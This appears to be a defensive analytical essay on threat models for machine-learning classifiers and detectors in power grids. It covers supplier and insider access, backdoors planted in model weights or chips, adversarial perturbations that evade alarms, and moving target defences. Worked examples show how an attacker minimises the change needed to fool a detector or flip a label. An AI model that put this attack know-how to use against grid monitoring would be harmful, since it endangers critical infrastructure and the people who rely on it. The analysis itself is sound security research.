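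The Midwest Reliability Organization oversees grid reliability in part of North America. Its *Risk Overview* advises utilities to defend themselves by writing more resilient equipment specifications, using contracts to make vendors improve their controls, and checking vendors for foreign involvement and changes of ownership. It does not assign these tasks to procurement staff specifically.

During the tender, each supplier knows its own bid, while procurement staff read all the bids. The staff may therefore learn technical details of products that this utility rejects but neighbouring utilities install.

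*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) describes a customer who hands over training data and settings and receives a finished model. The supplier that trains the model knows the architecture and every weight. It can also edit the weights directly, and the paper shows that planting a backdoor this way does not require the original training data. The utility's engineers, by contrast, supply the archive of past disturbances and its labels but may never see the weights.

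A device manufacturer can read a model only if the model runs inside the device. Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, consider a chip with a trained network wired into its circuits. An attacker in the chip's supply chain knows the architecture and all the weights, and can change both the weights and the circuits before shipment, but does not have the training or test data. A classifier running on an ordinary control-centre server would not expose its weights this way. The manufacturer's staff would still set the PMUs' calibration, which affects the measurements the classifier receives.

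This attacker does not know which cases the utility will try in the acceptance test, so the altered chip has to give normal answers on all ordinary inputs. A supplier who has seen the test cases has an easier task, which is a reason to keep some of them private.

After installation, control-centre staff can read the classifier's live inputs and outputs and change which PMUs feed it. The suppliers regain write access with each update, when the manufacturer issues new firmware or the vendor issues retrained weights. A utility that spent weeks testing the first version may spend far less time testing later ones.

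When the utility retires the classifier, copies may remain with the vendor, on back-up servers and in devices sent back for repair. *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (Spirito, Gomez and colleagues, 2022), a study of nuclear reactors led by Idaho National Laboratory, recommends protecting training and test data from when they are acquired until they are archived or destroyed. An old copy cannot affect the grid directly, but it may resemble a successor trained on the same archive.

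In the table, R is what a person in each position can normally read, and W is what they can write or decide. An asterisk marks the seven cells where a source supports at least part of the entry. The other 28 are inferences, and a utility should check them against its own contracts.

| Stage | Device manufacturer | Software vendor or integrator | Procurement staff | Control-centre staff | Outsider |
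|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | R: drafts open for comment; W: suggestions | R: drafts open for comment; W: suggestions | R: full document; W: commercial and security clauses* | R: full document; W: technical requirements | R: public notices; W: nothing |
| Tender | R: own bid; W: own bid | R: own bid; W: own bid | R: every bid; W: scores, contract terms, choice of supplier* | R: technical parts of bids; W: technical scores | R: public notices; W: nothing |
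| Training and build | R: models embedded in its devices; W: circuits, firmware, calibration* | R: weights, code, the utility's training data; W: weights and code* | R: progress reports; W: nothing | R: archive of past events; W: archive and labels | R: public or historical data; W: nothing* |
| Acceptance test | R: results for its devices; W: corrected firmware | R: results, perhaps test cases; W: corrected weights | R: results; W: criteria, final acceptance | R: results and test cases; W: test cases | R: nothing; W: nothing |
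| Installation and use | R: device settings; W: device settings | R: site configuration; W: the installed model, until handover | R: delivery records; W: nothing | R: live inputs and outputs; W: settings, choice of inputs | R: local measurements, past outputs; W: data on a link they have broken into* |
| Update and maintenance | R: diagnostics from many customers; W: firmware or commands at many sites* | R: error logs, new training data; W: new weights for many customers | R: change notices; W: contract renewals | R: release notes; W: date of installation | R: public release notes; W: whatever a stolen account allows |
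| Retirement | R: data in returned devices; W: nothing | R: its own copies of model and data; W: those copies | R: disposal records; W: disposal terms | R: archived models and data; W: the archive | R: discarded or resold equipment; W: nothing |

### What each position lacks

A manufacturer's employee can reach many utilities at once, because the same firmware goes into every unit of a product. Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller* describes a similar concentration in grid batteries. Great Britain has roughly 1,400 of them, but far fewer platforms control them. Some platforms belong to manufacturers and others to optimisers, firms that trade a battery's output for its owner. Several platforms direct hundreds of megawatts across sites with different owners. The article also reports a security firm's estimates of how many batteries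 an attacker would need, but two of these differ by a factor of about a hundred and the firm does not reconcile them, so the concentration of control is the more useful finding.

This employee usually lacks knowledge of any one grid. The developer of a meter's firmware may not know which substation the meter will go to, let alone the current topology, so an attack of the a = Hc kind would need information from elsewhere. The event classifier shows that some attacks need much less. Suppose one manufacturer made 30 of the 40 PMUs, all with equal weight, and altered firmware could shift each report by the 0.1 Hz that escapes notice. The average then moves by up to

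0.1 × 30/40 = 0.075 Hz

which is more than the 0.05 Hz needed to flip the label. The developer would need neither the weights nor a map of the grid. Had the utility bought 20 PMUs from each of two manufacturers, either one could move the average by at most 0.05 Hz, which just falls short. With four manufacturers the limit would be 0.025 Hz.

However, two brands are not always independent. A NIST case study of utility supply chains places meters, sensors and controllers in the second tier of suppliers, and the circuits and boards inside them in the third, where utilities have the least visibility. Rogue code could enter a product at the third tier, long before a utility connects it. Zografopoulos and colleagues add in their 2021 framework that grid devices typically contain off-the-shelf components and inherit their flaws, so PMUs from competing manufacturers may share a weakness.

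Procurement staff partly decide how many manufacturers are used, so an insider among them can have considerable influence with almost no technical write access. Such a person could favour a product with a weak update process, remove a requirement for independent retraining or give one bidder the acceptance criteria early. None of these actions gives the insider control of the classifier, so somebody else would have to exploit the result. They are also hard to recognise as an attack, because honest buyers sometimes choose weaker products that are cheaper, and a reviewer cannot infer intent from the choice alone. However, purchases leave documents that defenders can check, and they usually need approval from several people.

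Control-centre staff know one grid well and can change live settings there, but have no reach into other utilities.

An outsider starts with none of this access and has to obtain each item separately. *Attack on Grid Event Cause Analysis* (2019) assumes a black-box attacker partly because several layers of security protect the parameters of models inside a utility's control room. That attacker has only a small portion of the voltage and current data. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) does not allow its black-box attacker to query the anomaly detector, because a test input could raise the alarm.

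*HKD-ACPA* (2026) also assumes that the attacker cannot make live queries but has local measurements and a record of the detector's past outputs. This is a weaker assumption than white-box access, but utilities do not normally publish what their attack detectors flag, so an outsider would presumably have to steal the record first.

The risk of being noticed grows with each theft or break-in an attack requires. Suppose an attacker needs four items, each requiring a separate theft or break-in with an independent 80% chance of going unnoticed. The chance that all four go unnoticed is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. An insider who already has three of the items needs only one theft or break-in, so the chance of going unnoticed is 80%. These numbers are invented, and real break-ins are not independent, because one success can yield several items or make the next easier.

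*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives examples of how an attacker might obtain a copy of a learned controller that manages electricity demand. It might come from a back-up server, a compromised employee or low-level access to the computer that runs the controller. The attacker would still need write access to the sensor readings. According to the paper, getting both the copy and this write access is easier than taking control of the controller itself, so an outsider may need less access than a defender expects.

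### Who counts as an insider

An outsider who steals a vendor's password can do much of what the vendor's staff can do. Whether this person is an insider depends on whether the term describes who someone is, what they have permission to do or how much they are trusted.

In *Cybersecurity*, an essay for the US National Academy of Engineering, Beebe and Chang (2019) prefer to define insiders by trust. They divide human insiders into three types. A malicious insider intends harm, a non-malicious one knowingly breaks a rule for what seems to be the employer's good, and an unwitting one does not realise that anything is wrong, like an employee who opens a phishing email. They argue that the definition should also include trusted technology, such as personal phones, embedded devices, network equipment, software and AI. If other machines and people accept a device's output without checking it, corrupting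 the device has much the same effect as corrupting an employee. They criticise the 2012 US insider-threat policy for covering only people and treating technology only as a way to deter and detect them.

The essay is right that a utility that vets every engineer but never examines a relay's firmware has overlooked some of its exposure. Operators who act on a classifier's labels trust it in this same sense. But the wider definition covers nearly everything on a utility's network, and people and devices need different remedies. Background checks and attention to grievances do nothing to secure a relay, which needs signed firmware and independent tests. When someone has deliberately corrupted a device, the threat model must still describe that person's knowledge and resources.

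MRO's *Risk Overview* defines a malicious insider much more narrowly, as an employee, or a contractor or vendor "integrated into the workplace", who has motivation, knowledge and legitimate access. This includes a vendor's engineer who works in the control centre, but probably not a firmware developer who has never visited the utility, even though altered firmware could affect every customer. The recommended measures have the same limit, because a utility can vet people before giving them access but has no say in whom a chip supplier hires.

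Authorised access is a better test of who counts as an insider in a threat model. It includes the firmware developer but excludes the firmware itself and anyone who steals a password. The model still has to include the thief's access, so it needs separate entries for position and access. The thief may know little about the product and may lose access as soon as someone changes the password. The thief is also likely to use the account differently from its owner, which the utility could detect. A disloyal vendor employee is the account's normal user, so there may be no such difference to detect.

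The customer in the energy-theft study is another borderline case. The customer is an outsider because nobody has authorised the tampering, but starts with write access to a measurement.

### Eight scenarios from the nuclear sector

Spirito and colleagues wrote eight fictional scenarios to accompany their laboratory work on attacks against machine learning in nuclear plants. The scenarios are useful for grids because each attacker has a job, a motive and a limited set of permissions.

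| Attacker | Can read | Can write | How the attack comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| State team that phishes an executive and an engineer | Reports on the model, unprotected training data | The model's input data | An operator with a data-science background finds altered data |
| Freelance hacker with an accomplice inside | A copy of the model | Nothing; the accomplice installs the altered model | The plant shuts down and nobody finds the cause |
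| Oil executive who floods cloud servers with traffic | Public internet records | Nothing | Operators lose data at once |
| Man who phishes a part-time data scientist | The model and its training data | The model | A colleague notices worse performance |
| Maintenance worker who is hiding a mistake | Network traffic, but no documentation of the detector | Live measurements | The reactor loses coolant and shuts down |
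| Engineer who chairs the committee on new equipment | The type of model and some test data | The installed model, during maintenance | An intern experiments with old models |
| Consultant whom the plant once dismissed | Models in a mock environment | The live system, through a colleague's login | False alarms; the plant suspects him but has no proof |
| Programmer at the power company | A controller's code | The code before shipment | Investigators simulate the code after the damage |

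Five scenarios include a willing insider. The total rises to seven if employees who open phishing emails count as unwitting insiders. Neither figure measures how often insiders attack real plants, because the scenarios were invented to illustrate particular techniques.

None of the main characters who attack a learned component starts with all three of model knowledge, plant knowledge and write access. The maintenance worker knows the plant and can alter its measurements, but he spends three weeks working out how the learned detector behaves. During that time he assures the security team that the detector's alerts are errors, which an outsider making the same attempts could not do. The man who phishes the data scientist gains both the model and write access, but he understands the nuclear data poorly. His replacement model therefore performs worse than the original, and a colleague of the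 data scientist becomes suspicious.

The committee chair is the closest to a procurement insider. He assesses replacements for the plant's ageing equipment, so he knows which systems will change and when. The plant limits him to two of its laboratory networks, and he has to pass what he learns to an outside hacker who can build the altered model. That model performs slightly better than the original in normal use, so an acceptance test based on accuracy alone would favour it. The scenario suggests that a procurement role provides valuable information, but the attack also depends on the chair's access as an engineer, which lets him swap the models himself during maintenance. A purchasing officer normally could not do this.

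The consultant's case shows how a supplier can bring back someone the utility has excluded. The plant dismissed him nine years earlier and would flag any attempt he made to reach its systems, but the consultancy hires him anyway, and he works for months without meeting anyone from the plant. A colleague finally helps him talk his way into the control room. Commenting on the scenario, Spirito calls this step unlikely to succeed and suggests that the consultant would do better to get the colleague to install the altered files unknowingly.

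The last scenario is titled "Supply Chain Attack", but its programmer works for the power company that is opening the plant, and he alters an ordinary controller program with no machine-learning component. So even this set of eight includes no firmware developer at an independent manufacturer, the person who could affect the most utilities.

The committee chair's attack succeeds and gets him the promotion he wanted. Months later, the plant gives an intern some old models to experiment with, and the intern notices that one of them fails whenever a certain sequence of common values appears. If the plant had deleted its retired models, it would have had fewer copies to protect from theft but would also have destroyed the evidence.

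## Kerckhoffs's principle when the model or its training data leaks

Deleting a retired model doesn't remove copies that people have already taken. Nineteenth-century armies had the same problem with codebooks. Their experience led to Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a replaceable secret key.

### The rule of 1883

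In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. The third is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. The other four are that the cipher be unbreakable in practice, work by telegraph, need only one person to carry and operate it, and be easy to use.

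Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the tables, codebooks and machines, and he treated the key separately. He argued that an army that gives a codebook to many officers risks losing it whenever one of them fights a battle. He added that this argument holds even if the staff are honest. His examples include a Spaniard who stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lérida.

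Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries thought a weak cipher was good enough, because orders are out of date within three or four hours and the army can always change the key. Kerckhoffs answered that some messages stay sensitive for much longer, such as one from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. An enemy who breaks one message can also immediately read every later message in the same key. He considered the ability to change keys essential, but thought it a mistake to count on doing so throughout a long campaign. A utility should be equally cautious, since a replaceable secret helps only if someone replaces it, either on a schedule or after noticing a leak.

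Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, extends the second and third requirements to any security system, arguing that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. He also quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon's shorter version, "the enemy knows the system". Under the principle, a utility may keep its models secret, but designers should make sure that the grid would still be safe if someone else published them.

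### Looking for the key in a classifier

The training algorithm and architecture of a learned component correspond to the cipher machine. The weights are like the key in that they are a list of numbers that differs from one installation to the next, but they are learned from data, whereas a good key is random and unrelated to the messages. Someone with similar data can therefore train a model that behaves in much the same way without seeing the original weights. If a utility retrains on the same archive after a leak, the new model will also resemble the stolen one.

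Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, used this argument to justify an attacker with complete knowledge. Their detector computes the average c of past data points and flags a new point x if

‖x − c‖ > r

where r is a fixed radius. The detector keeps updating c as data arrive, so an attacker can add points just inside the radius and drag the average step by step towards the point they want it to accept. Kloft and Laskov take for granted that the attacker knows the algorithm. They concede that the training data and the fitted model may be harder to get, but reply that an attacker can eavesdrop on the application that the detector protects and collect roughly the same normal data.

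That reply is stronger for the web traffic in Kloft and Laskov's experiments than for a grid, because a single tap near a web server may capture most of what its detector learns from, while a tap on one substation's link captures a small part of what a control centre receives. An intruder in the phasor data concentrator would be much closer to the position they describe.

The attacker can read everything and add new points, but cannot change stored ones. If the detector remembers a fixed number of points and the attacker controls all the traffic, the number of false points needed grows only in proportion to the distance the average must move. If the attacker controls a limited share of the traffic, or must avoid causing too many false alarms, there can be a strict upper limit on how far the average moves, however much the attacker knows. The detector can meet Kerckhoffs's standard without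 a key because its security comes from limits on write access.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the principle to testing in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that developers should evaluate a defence against an attacker who knows exactly how it works and has adapted to it, and they see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

They do allow the defender a small secret, provided that an efficient procedure can generate a new one after a leak and that someone who can query the system learns nothing about it. Random numbers that the model draws afresh for every input qualify, even if the attacker knows their distribution, but a fixed random number added to every output does not. For example, if a vendor hides the event classifier's score by always adding 0.02, an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate a score of −0.05, see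 the system output −0.03, and subtract to find the secret.

An ordinary classifier's weights fail the second condition because its outputs depend on them, so queries reveal something about the weights. Whether the weights also fail the first condition depends on what replacing them involves.

### What each leaked item is worth

The architecture is probably the least useful part of a leak to an attacker. *Attack on Grid Event Cause Analysis* does not treat an unknown architecture as a real obstacle, because an attacker who knows that the model takes in voltages and outputs event types can choose a suitable design. The paper's surrogate had a different architecture from the target and was trained on 150 events, compared with the target's 940. At one attack strength, 76% of the altered inputs prepared on the surrogate also fooled the target. However, both models were trained on simulations of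 the same nine-bus grid, so the surrogate had better data than an outsider would usually find. A utility can replace a leaked architecture by designing and testing a new model, but it would gain little by doing so.

Training data helps an attacker much more, since it lets them build a good surrogate. Li, Yang and Sun (2020), in *SearchFromFree*, tested this on neural networks that detect electricity theft from smart-meter readings. One network was 97.5% accurate on ordinary test data. It caught almost none of the false readings that an attacker prepared with the network itself, and only about 20% of those prepared with a surrogate trained on a different but slightly overlapping set of records from the same Irish survey. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) notes that leaked operating data may also reveal the grid model.

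The defender cannot replace the training archive, because it records past events. Its value to an attacker declines as the utility builds lines and customers change their habits. A load forecaster may have a largely new archive after a few years, but a classifier of rare disturbances may depend on the same few events for a decade.

With the weights, an attacker can calculate the most effective change to an input instead of estimating it. They can also rehearse the attack on their own computer, where a failed attempt raises no alarm. Replacing the weights can take very little computing. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, adapted a neural-network detector to a changed 14-bus test grid in 19 seconds, using a model they had prepared for such changes. A utility would still have to repeat its acceptance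 tests, and might have to wait for the vendor. The new weights must also behave differently from the old ones. Chen and colleagues wanted a set of models that no single attack could fool all at once, so they shifted each model's weights at random and retrained each on different examples.

Preprocessing turns raw measurements into the model's input. In the event-cause study, it combines the three voltages at each site into one signal, scales it and stacks the signals from all sites into an image. An attacker who has the weights but not the preprocessing steps knows how to change the image, but not which voltages would produce the change. Carlini and colleagues point out that research often ignores this difficulty by letting the attacker alter the model's inputs directly. Not having the steps may not delay an expert for long, because many of them are standard. A utility can change the steps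 in software, but then has to retrain the model, which was built for data in the old form.

An attacker who knows the alarm threshold knows how large a change will pass unnoticed. The threshold is a single number, so the operator can replace it in minutes, but the need to limit false alarms leaves little freedom in choosing a new one. Suppose a check flags any reading that is too far from its expected value, and ordinary errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The threshold is 2.58σ if the operator accepts one false alarm in 100 readings, and 3.29σ for one in 1,000. An attacker who replaces the reading without knowing which threshold applies can stay just below 2.58σ and give up only about a fifth of the deviation that the looser threshold would allow.

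A utility can thus quickly change the threshold, whose secrecy protects little, but cannot change the archive, whose secrecy protects a good deal.

### A classifier with two measurements

A small example shows how much protection secret weights can give. Suppose a classifier takes two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and raises an alarm when 3x₁ + 4x₂ exceeds a fixed limit. The present readings put this sum 10 above the limit, so an attacker must lower it by 10 to silence the alarm. If the attacker lowers the two readings by d₁ and d₂, the size of the attack is the length of the change, L = √(d₁² + d₂²), and longer changes are easier to notice.

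The weights (3, 4) have length √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the attacker's change makes an angle θ with them, the sum falls by 5L cos θ. The attack therefore needs

L = 10 / (5 cos θ) = 2 / cos θ

An attacker who knows the weights can bring θ to zero by lowering the two readings by 1.2 and 1.6, a change of Euclidean length 2. An attacker who has only a surrogate model chooses the changes using the surrogate's weights instead.

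| Attacker | Direction of the change | cos θ | Length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the weights | (3, 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Has a surrogate with the weights swapped | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 2.08 |
| Has a surrogate that uses only the second measurement | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Has a surrogate that uses only the first measurement | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 3.33 |
| Knows the weights but can alter only the first measurement | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 3.33 |

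If the weights are secret, the attacker needs a change 1/cos θ times as long, which is only 4% longer for the surrogate with swapped weights. Secrecy prevents an attack only if some other check limits the change to a length between 2 and what the surrogate needs. With a limit of 2.2, for example, secrecy would stop both one-measurement surrogates but not the swapped one. A limit of 1.9 would stop all five attackers even if the utility published the weights.

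An attacker who knows the model but can alter only one meter needs to make as large a change as an attacker working from the worst surrogate model. Authenticating the second measurement therefore forces an attacker who already has the weights to make a larger change, which secrecy cannot do.

The table slightly overstates how well surrogates work, because an attacker using one does not know the true margin of 10 and may stop too soon or go further than necessary. Not knowing the weights is also a greater handicap when there are more measurements. With 100 measurements, the magnitude of cos θ for a random direction is typically about 0.1, so the change must be about ten times as long as one made with the true weights. Half of all random directions raise the sum instead of lowering it. But an attacker with similar training data can choose a much better direction than a random one, so a utility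 that relies on secret weights is in practice relying on secret data too.

In a neural network, the best attack direction changes from one input to the next. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense Methods for Power Quality Recognition*, therefore treat the boundary between two labels as flat near the current input, take a small step and recalculate. The 2/cos θ formula holds roughly for each step. Over a longer path, the surrogate's boundary may curve away from the target's, and the attack may then need a far larger change to the input than the formula predicts, or never succeed.

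Keeping a model secret can also give little protection, because networks trained on similar data often learn similar boundaries. Tian and colleagues also computed a single change in advance that fooled a network on most signals, and it transferred from surrogate to target better than changes made for individual signals. Even having the weights can mislead an attacker, because in some networks the score hardly responds to small changes and so gives no useful direction. Carlini and colleagues warn developers not to mistake this for security, since an attacker can recover a direction by querying the model or using a different measure of error. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much secrecy protects a nonlinear model.

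### Changing the grid to restore a secret

If neither the weights nor the data can serve as a key, a defender can try to add one. Moving target defence does this by regularly changing something that the attacker needs to know. In grids it usually changes line reactance, which opposes alternating current and helps determine how power divides among parallel routes. Utilities can adjust reactance with distributed flexible AC transmission system (D-FACTS) devices.

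The reactances help determine the table H, which an attacker needs in order to build false data of the form a = Hc. After the operator changes the reactances, the control centre uses a new table H′. An attack based on H then leaves a trace in the residual, unless Hc equals H′c′ for some list c′. The settings resemble a key in that the attacker may know the method, the locations of the devices and last week's settings, as long as the current settings remain secret.

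In the earlier example, the three meters should read x, x and 2x, and the test missed false data of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. Suppose the operator lowers one reactance so that the third meter should read 2.2x. The same false data now add a residual of length 0.05, which is less than the 0.09 that ordinary noise produced. If the third meter should read 3x, they add 0.21, which the test could detect. A small change in reactance may therefore fail to expose the false data, while a large one diverts power from the routes the operator would have chosen.

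Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids*, showed that randomly chosen changes cannot guarantee detection, and gave criteria for choosing effective ones. The effective changes could noticeably raise operating costs. *Multi-stage Moving Target Defense* (2022) explains this trade-off by noting that the devices' main purpose is to reduce power losses. *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) cites a 14-bus simulation in which adjusting five lines cut losses from 3.51 to 3.35 megawatts, about 5%. An operator who sets the same devices for defence may lose some of that saving.

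Chen and colleagues extended the method to learned detectors. Their attacker knows H and every weight of the original neural network, and designs false data to pass both the residual test and the network. The defence replaces the single network with ten variants that vote, and renews all ten periodically. It can also change the reactances. The results below are for the 14-bus grid.

| Defence | Attacks detected | Preparation time | Added generation cost |
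|---|---|---|---|
| Ten networks, six of them also trained on sample attacks | 94.2% | 3,832 seconds | None |
| Large reactance change with the residual test alone | Over 99% | None | 1.6% |
| Large reactance change and one retrained network | Over 99% | 19 seconds | 1.6% |
| Small reactance change and ten networks, one also trained on sample attacks | Over 99% | 1,551 seconds | 0.1% |

With the small reactance change alone, the residual test detected only 9% of the attacks, so adding the networks makes detection much better. The combination is also far cheaper than a large reactance change. For an operator whose generation costs $5 billion a year, the combination would cost $5 million (0.1%) and the large change $80 million (1.6%). Chen and colleagues exclude the price of the devices that change the reactances, because they assume the utility already owns them. They suggest changing the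 reactances every few hours and preparing the next set of networks in the meantime.

The same paper reports that four fixed defences, including two kinds of training on sample attacks, detected none of the attacks. The comparison favours the moving defence because its attackers knew only the original grid and network, while the attackers of the fixed defences knew the current settings. The gap between 0% and 99% therefore shows the value of denying an attacker up-to-date knowledge, and is weaker evidence of how the new networks would perform if their weights leaked as well. Kerckhoffs's principle allows the defender such a secret, but it has to stay secret until the next change, and a control-room engineer who sets the reactances would know them immediately.

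The settings also partly fail Carlini and colleagues' second condition, because the grid's measurements gradually reveal them. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* warns that an attacker with partial or delayed knowledge could observe successive settings and learn how the defence chooses them. It also notes that some versions of the defence need heavy computation and that frequent switching wears out devices. This wear gives operators a reason to change the settings less often than the plan requires, which is the failure Kerckhoffs predicted for keys in a long campaign.

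*ROAM* (2026) proposes a secret that does not affect the flow of power. The method keeps reshuffling which identification number belongs to which sensor, so an attacker can't tell which reading to alter. The control centre recovers part of the correct order from a secret seed, a number that it can replace like a key, and the rest with a learned model. In simulations on grids of up to 118 buses, the method detected over 93% of attacks. A leaked seed should expose only the sensors that depend on it, although the full system has not yet been tested in that case. Reshuffling also creates a blind period, which lasted up to 12.8% of the decision cycle in real-time tests.

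### The dispute over realistic attackers

Researchers who accept Kerckhoffs's principle still disagree about which attackers a grid study should simulate. The event-cause study assumes a black-box attacker, partly because of the layered security around a control room. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) exclude black-box attacks from *QSTAformer*, a study of voltage-stability assessment, arguing that such attacks need many queries, reveal little about the model and are easier to detect in critical infrastructure. They study white-box attacks and a gray-box attacker who knows the input type and sees output probabilities, which they consider closer to real access.

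Part of this disagreement is about definitions. The black-box attacker in *QSTAformer* learns by querying the target, which a control centre might well notice. The one in the event-cause study collects past events to train a surrogate and never queries the target, so an argument about suspicious queries does not apply. The label "black-box" covers both attackers, so it is more useful to ask where the attacker's data would come from.

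Tian and colleagues use a white-box attacker to find an upper bound on the damage, though they admit that it may not represent practical cases. They add that an insider or an intruder could obtain the model's parameters. Li, Yang and Sun similarly call the black-box attacker the practical case for electricity theft and include a white-box attacker as the worst case, by analogy with Kerckhoffs's principle.

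Such an upper bound applies only to the attack methods tested. Carlini and colleagues note that finding the true worst case usually takes too much computing, so even an evaluation with full knowledge may miss a stronger attack. If a white-box attack succeeds, a utility can conclude that the model depends on secrecy or some other safeguard.

A utility manager could object that worst-case planning wastes money. A budget spent defending against attackers who have all of a model's weights can't be used to patch gateways or check remote-access accounts, which less sophisticated attackers are more likely to exploit. Carlini and colleagues similarly concede that real attackers may have little financial reason to alter road signs to mislead self-driving cars, one of their field's standard examples. They also say that the purpose of an evaluation should determine how researchers carry it out.

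Testing against an attacker with full knowledge takes little effort, because the developer already has the model and doesn't need to simulate a theft. The test can even save money by showing that hiding the weights would add little. In the two-measurement example, secrecy raised the length from 2 to 2.08 against an attacker with a good surrogate, while protecting one meter raised it to 3.33 against an attacker who knew everything. Worst-case tests can also reveal accidental failures. According to Carlini and colleagues, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion cases, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case may find the fault.

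This reply works for testing but only partly for defences, which cost money even if nobody attacks. The operator pays for a reactance change whenever it is in force, and Chen and colleagues note that training a detector on sample attacks can make it less accurate on ordinary data. Planners can therefore reasonably assume in every test that the attacker has full knowledge, but buy an expensive defence only after estimating how likely the attack is. The principle does not require them to assume that the attacker also has unlimited write access, and doing so would waste money.

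### What the enemy built

Kerckhoffs assumed that the enemy could capture, study and copy the cipher machine, but also that the machine worked as its designers intended. His principle offers no protection if the enemy made the machine. This matters for learned components because an insider at the supplier can write the weights as well as read them. If a vendor's engineer plants a backdoor, the engineer knows which input triggers it, but the utility can have every weight and still not know.

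Suppose someone adds a rule to the two-measurement classifier that silences the alarm whenever x₂ has one particular value. The attacker then only has to produce that value or wait for it to occur, rather than make a change of length 2. An inspector would see the rule at once in such a short formula. But the network that Chen and colleagues used for the simplified DC version of the 118-bus grid has about 750,000 weights, and an inspector could read all of them without recognising such a rule.

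## Experiments that vary what the attacker knows

To measure how much secrecy helps the defender, a researcher would attack the same model twice, with the same write access and on the same grid, changing only what the attacker knows. Most experiments instead test a single attacker, and those that test several often change the attack method or the data as well.

Zografopoulos and colleagues describe the early experiments on power systems as largely adapted from computer vision. That approach suited the 2022 power-quality study by Tian and colleagues, whose classifier labels the shape of a waveform. As with a picture, an attacker can alter any part of a waveform without contradicting readings from other meters. Later experiments targeted components that read many points of the grid at once, where an attacker's success also depends on how much they know about the grid and how many meters they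 can alter.

### An event classifier with and without its weights

Bahwal and colleagues come closest to the ideal comparison. Their test grid is a synthetic 500-bus model of South Carolina with 90 generators and 206 loads. They simulated 1,500 disturbances, half losses of generation and half losses of load, and recorded each for 11 seconds at 95 PMUs. The classifier has to distinguish the two types.

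A preliminary step describes each disturbance as a sum of a few oscillations that die away. Each oscillation has a frequency and a damping rate, plus a size and a phase angle at every PMU, but the step keeps the sizes and angles only for the 20 PMUs with the strongest response. Two kinds of model are then trained on these numbers instead of the raw signals. Logistic regression multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, while gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many tiny decision trees, each of which applies one test to one number.

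Both attackers in the study know the true label and how the preliminary step works. They shift the numbers in the direction that most favours the wrong label, convert the result back into signals for the PMUs they control, and repeat until the label changes or they run out of attempts. The size of each oscillation must stay between 0.8 and 2 times its original value.

The white-box attacker also has the model's parameters. When this attacker controlled only two or three PMUs, both models' scores fell to almost 0%. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a random loss of generation and a random loss of load in the right order. Random guessing would score 50%, so a score near 0% means the model ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. A tool that gives wrong answers with high confidence could mislead operators for longer than one that gives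 random answers, which they might notice.

The averaging classifier in the earlier example failed only once an attacker controlled 21 of 40 PMUs. Part of the difference probably comes from the rule that keeps only the 20 strongest signals. The attacker amplifies the signals from the two compromised PMUs until they are among those 20, and so controls two signals out of 20 instead of two out of 95. A designer could remove this advantage by using a fixed set of PMUs or by rejecting any response much stronger than its neighbours'.

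The gray-box attacker doesn't know which model the operator uses. To simulate this, Bahwal and colleagues prepared attacks on logistic regression and tried them on gradient boosting, then did the reverse. They trained each model on a separate 40% of the events. The attacks still lowered the scores significantly, but by less than in the white-box tests, and gradient boosting resisted them better. Against logistic regression, controlling more PMUs sometimes made the attack weaker, because changes designed for one model can push the other in the wrong direction.

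This comparison probably overstates the value of secrecy. The gray-box attacker always has both the wrong type of model and different training data, so the experiment can't separate their effects. An attacker who guessed the right type and trained it on similar data might do nearly as well as one with the real weights. On the other hand, nothing in the experiment checks the altered signals before they reach the classifier, so both attackers look stronger than they would in a control centre with such a check.

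### Attackers who never query the target

An attacker with no copy of the model could try to learn about it by sending it inputs and observing the outputs. The industrial-control study *Constrained Concealment Attacks* excludes such queries from its threat model, as does *HKD-ACPA*, whose attacker instead has a record of the detector's past outputs.

The detector in this study identifies which transmission lines an attacker has damaged. The attacker disconnects lines in one area or changes their electrical properties, and blocks the measurements from that area. They also falsify some readings from neighbouring buses, so that the detector misses damaged lines and reports intact ones as damaged. The attacker knows the layout and line parameters of the area but not of the whole grid.

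The attacker trains a surrogate on the record of past outputs to reproduce the detector's answers, a technique called distillation. This is difficult because the two models have different inputs. The detector loses the readings from the blocked area, while the attacker has readings from that area and its neighbours but little else. The attacker therefore trains a second model to correct the surrogate's remaining errors. The corrected surrogate matched 88% of the detector's decisions about individual lines on a 30-bus test grid and 89% on a 118-bus grid.

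In the main test, the attacker could change at most nine readings, each by no more than about 25%. On the 30-bus grid, the attack lowered the detector's F1 score from 0.77 to 0.52, while the better of two rival attacks that could query the live detector lowered it to 0.53. On the 118-bus grid, the attack lowered the score from 0.75 to 0.63, while the better query attack lowered it to 0.66.

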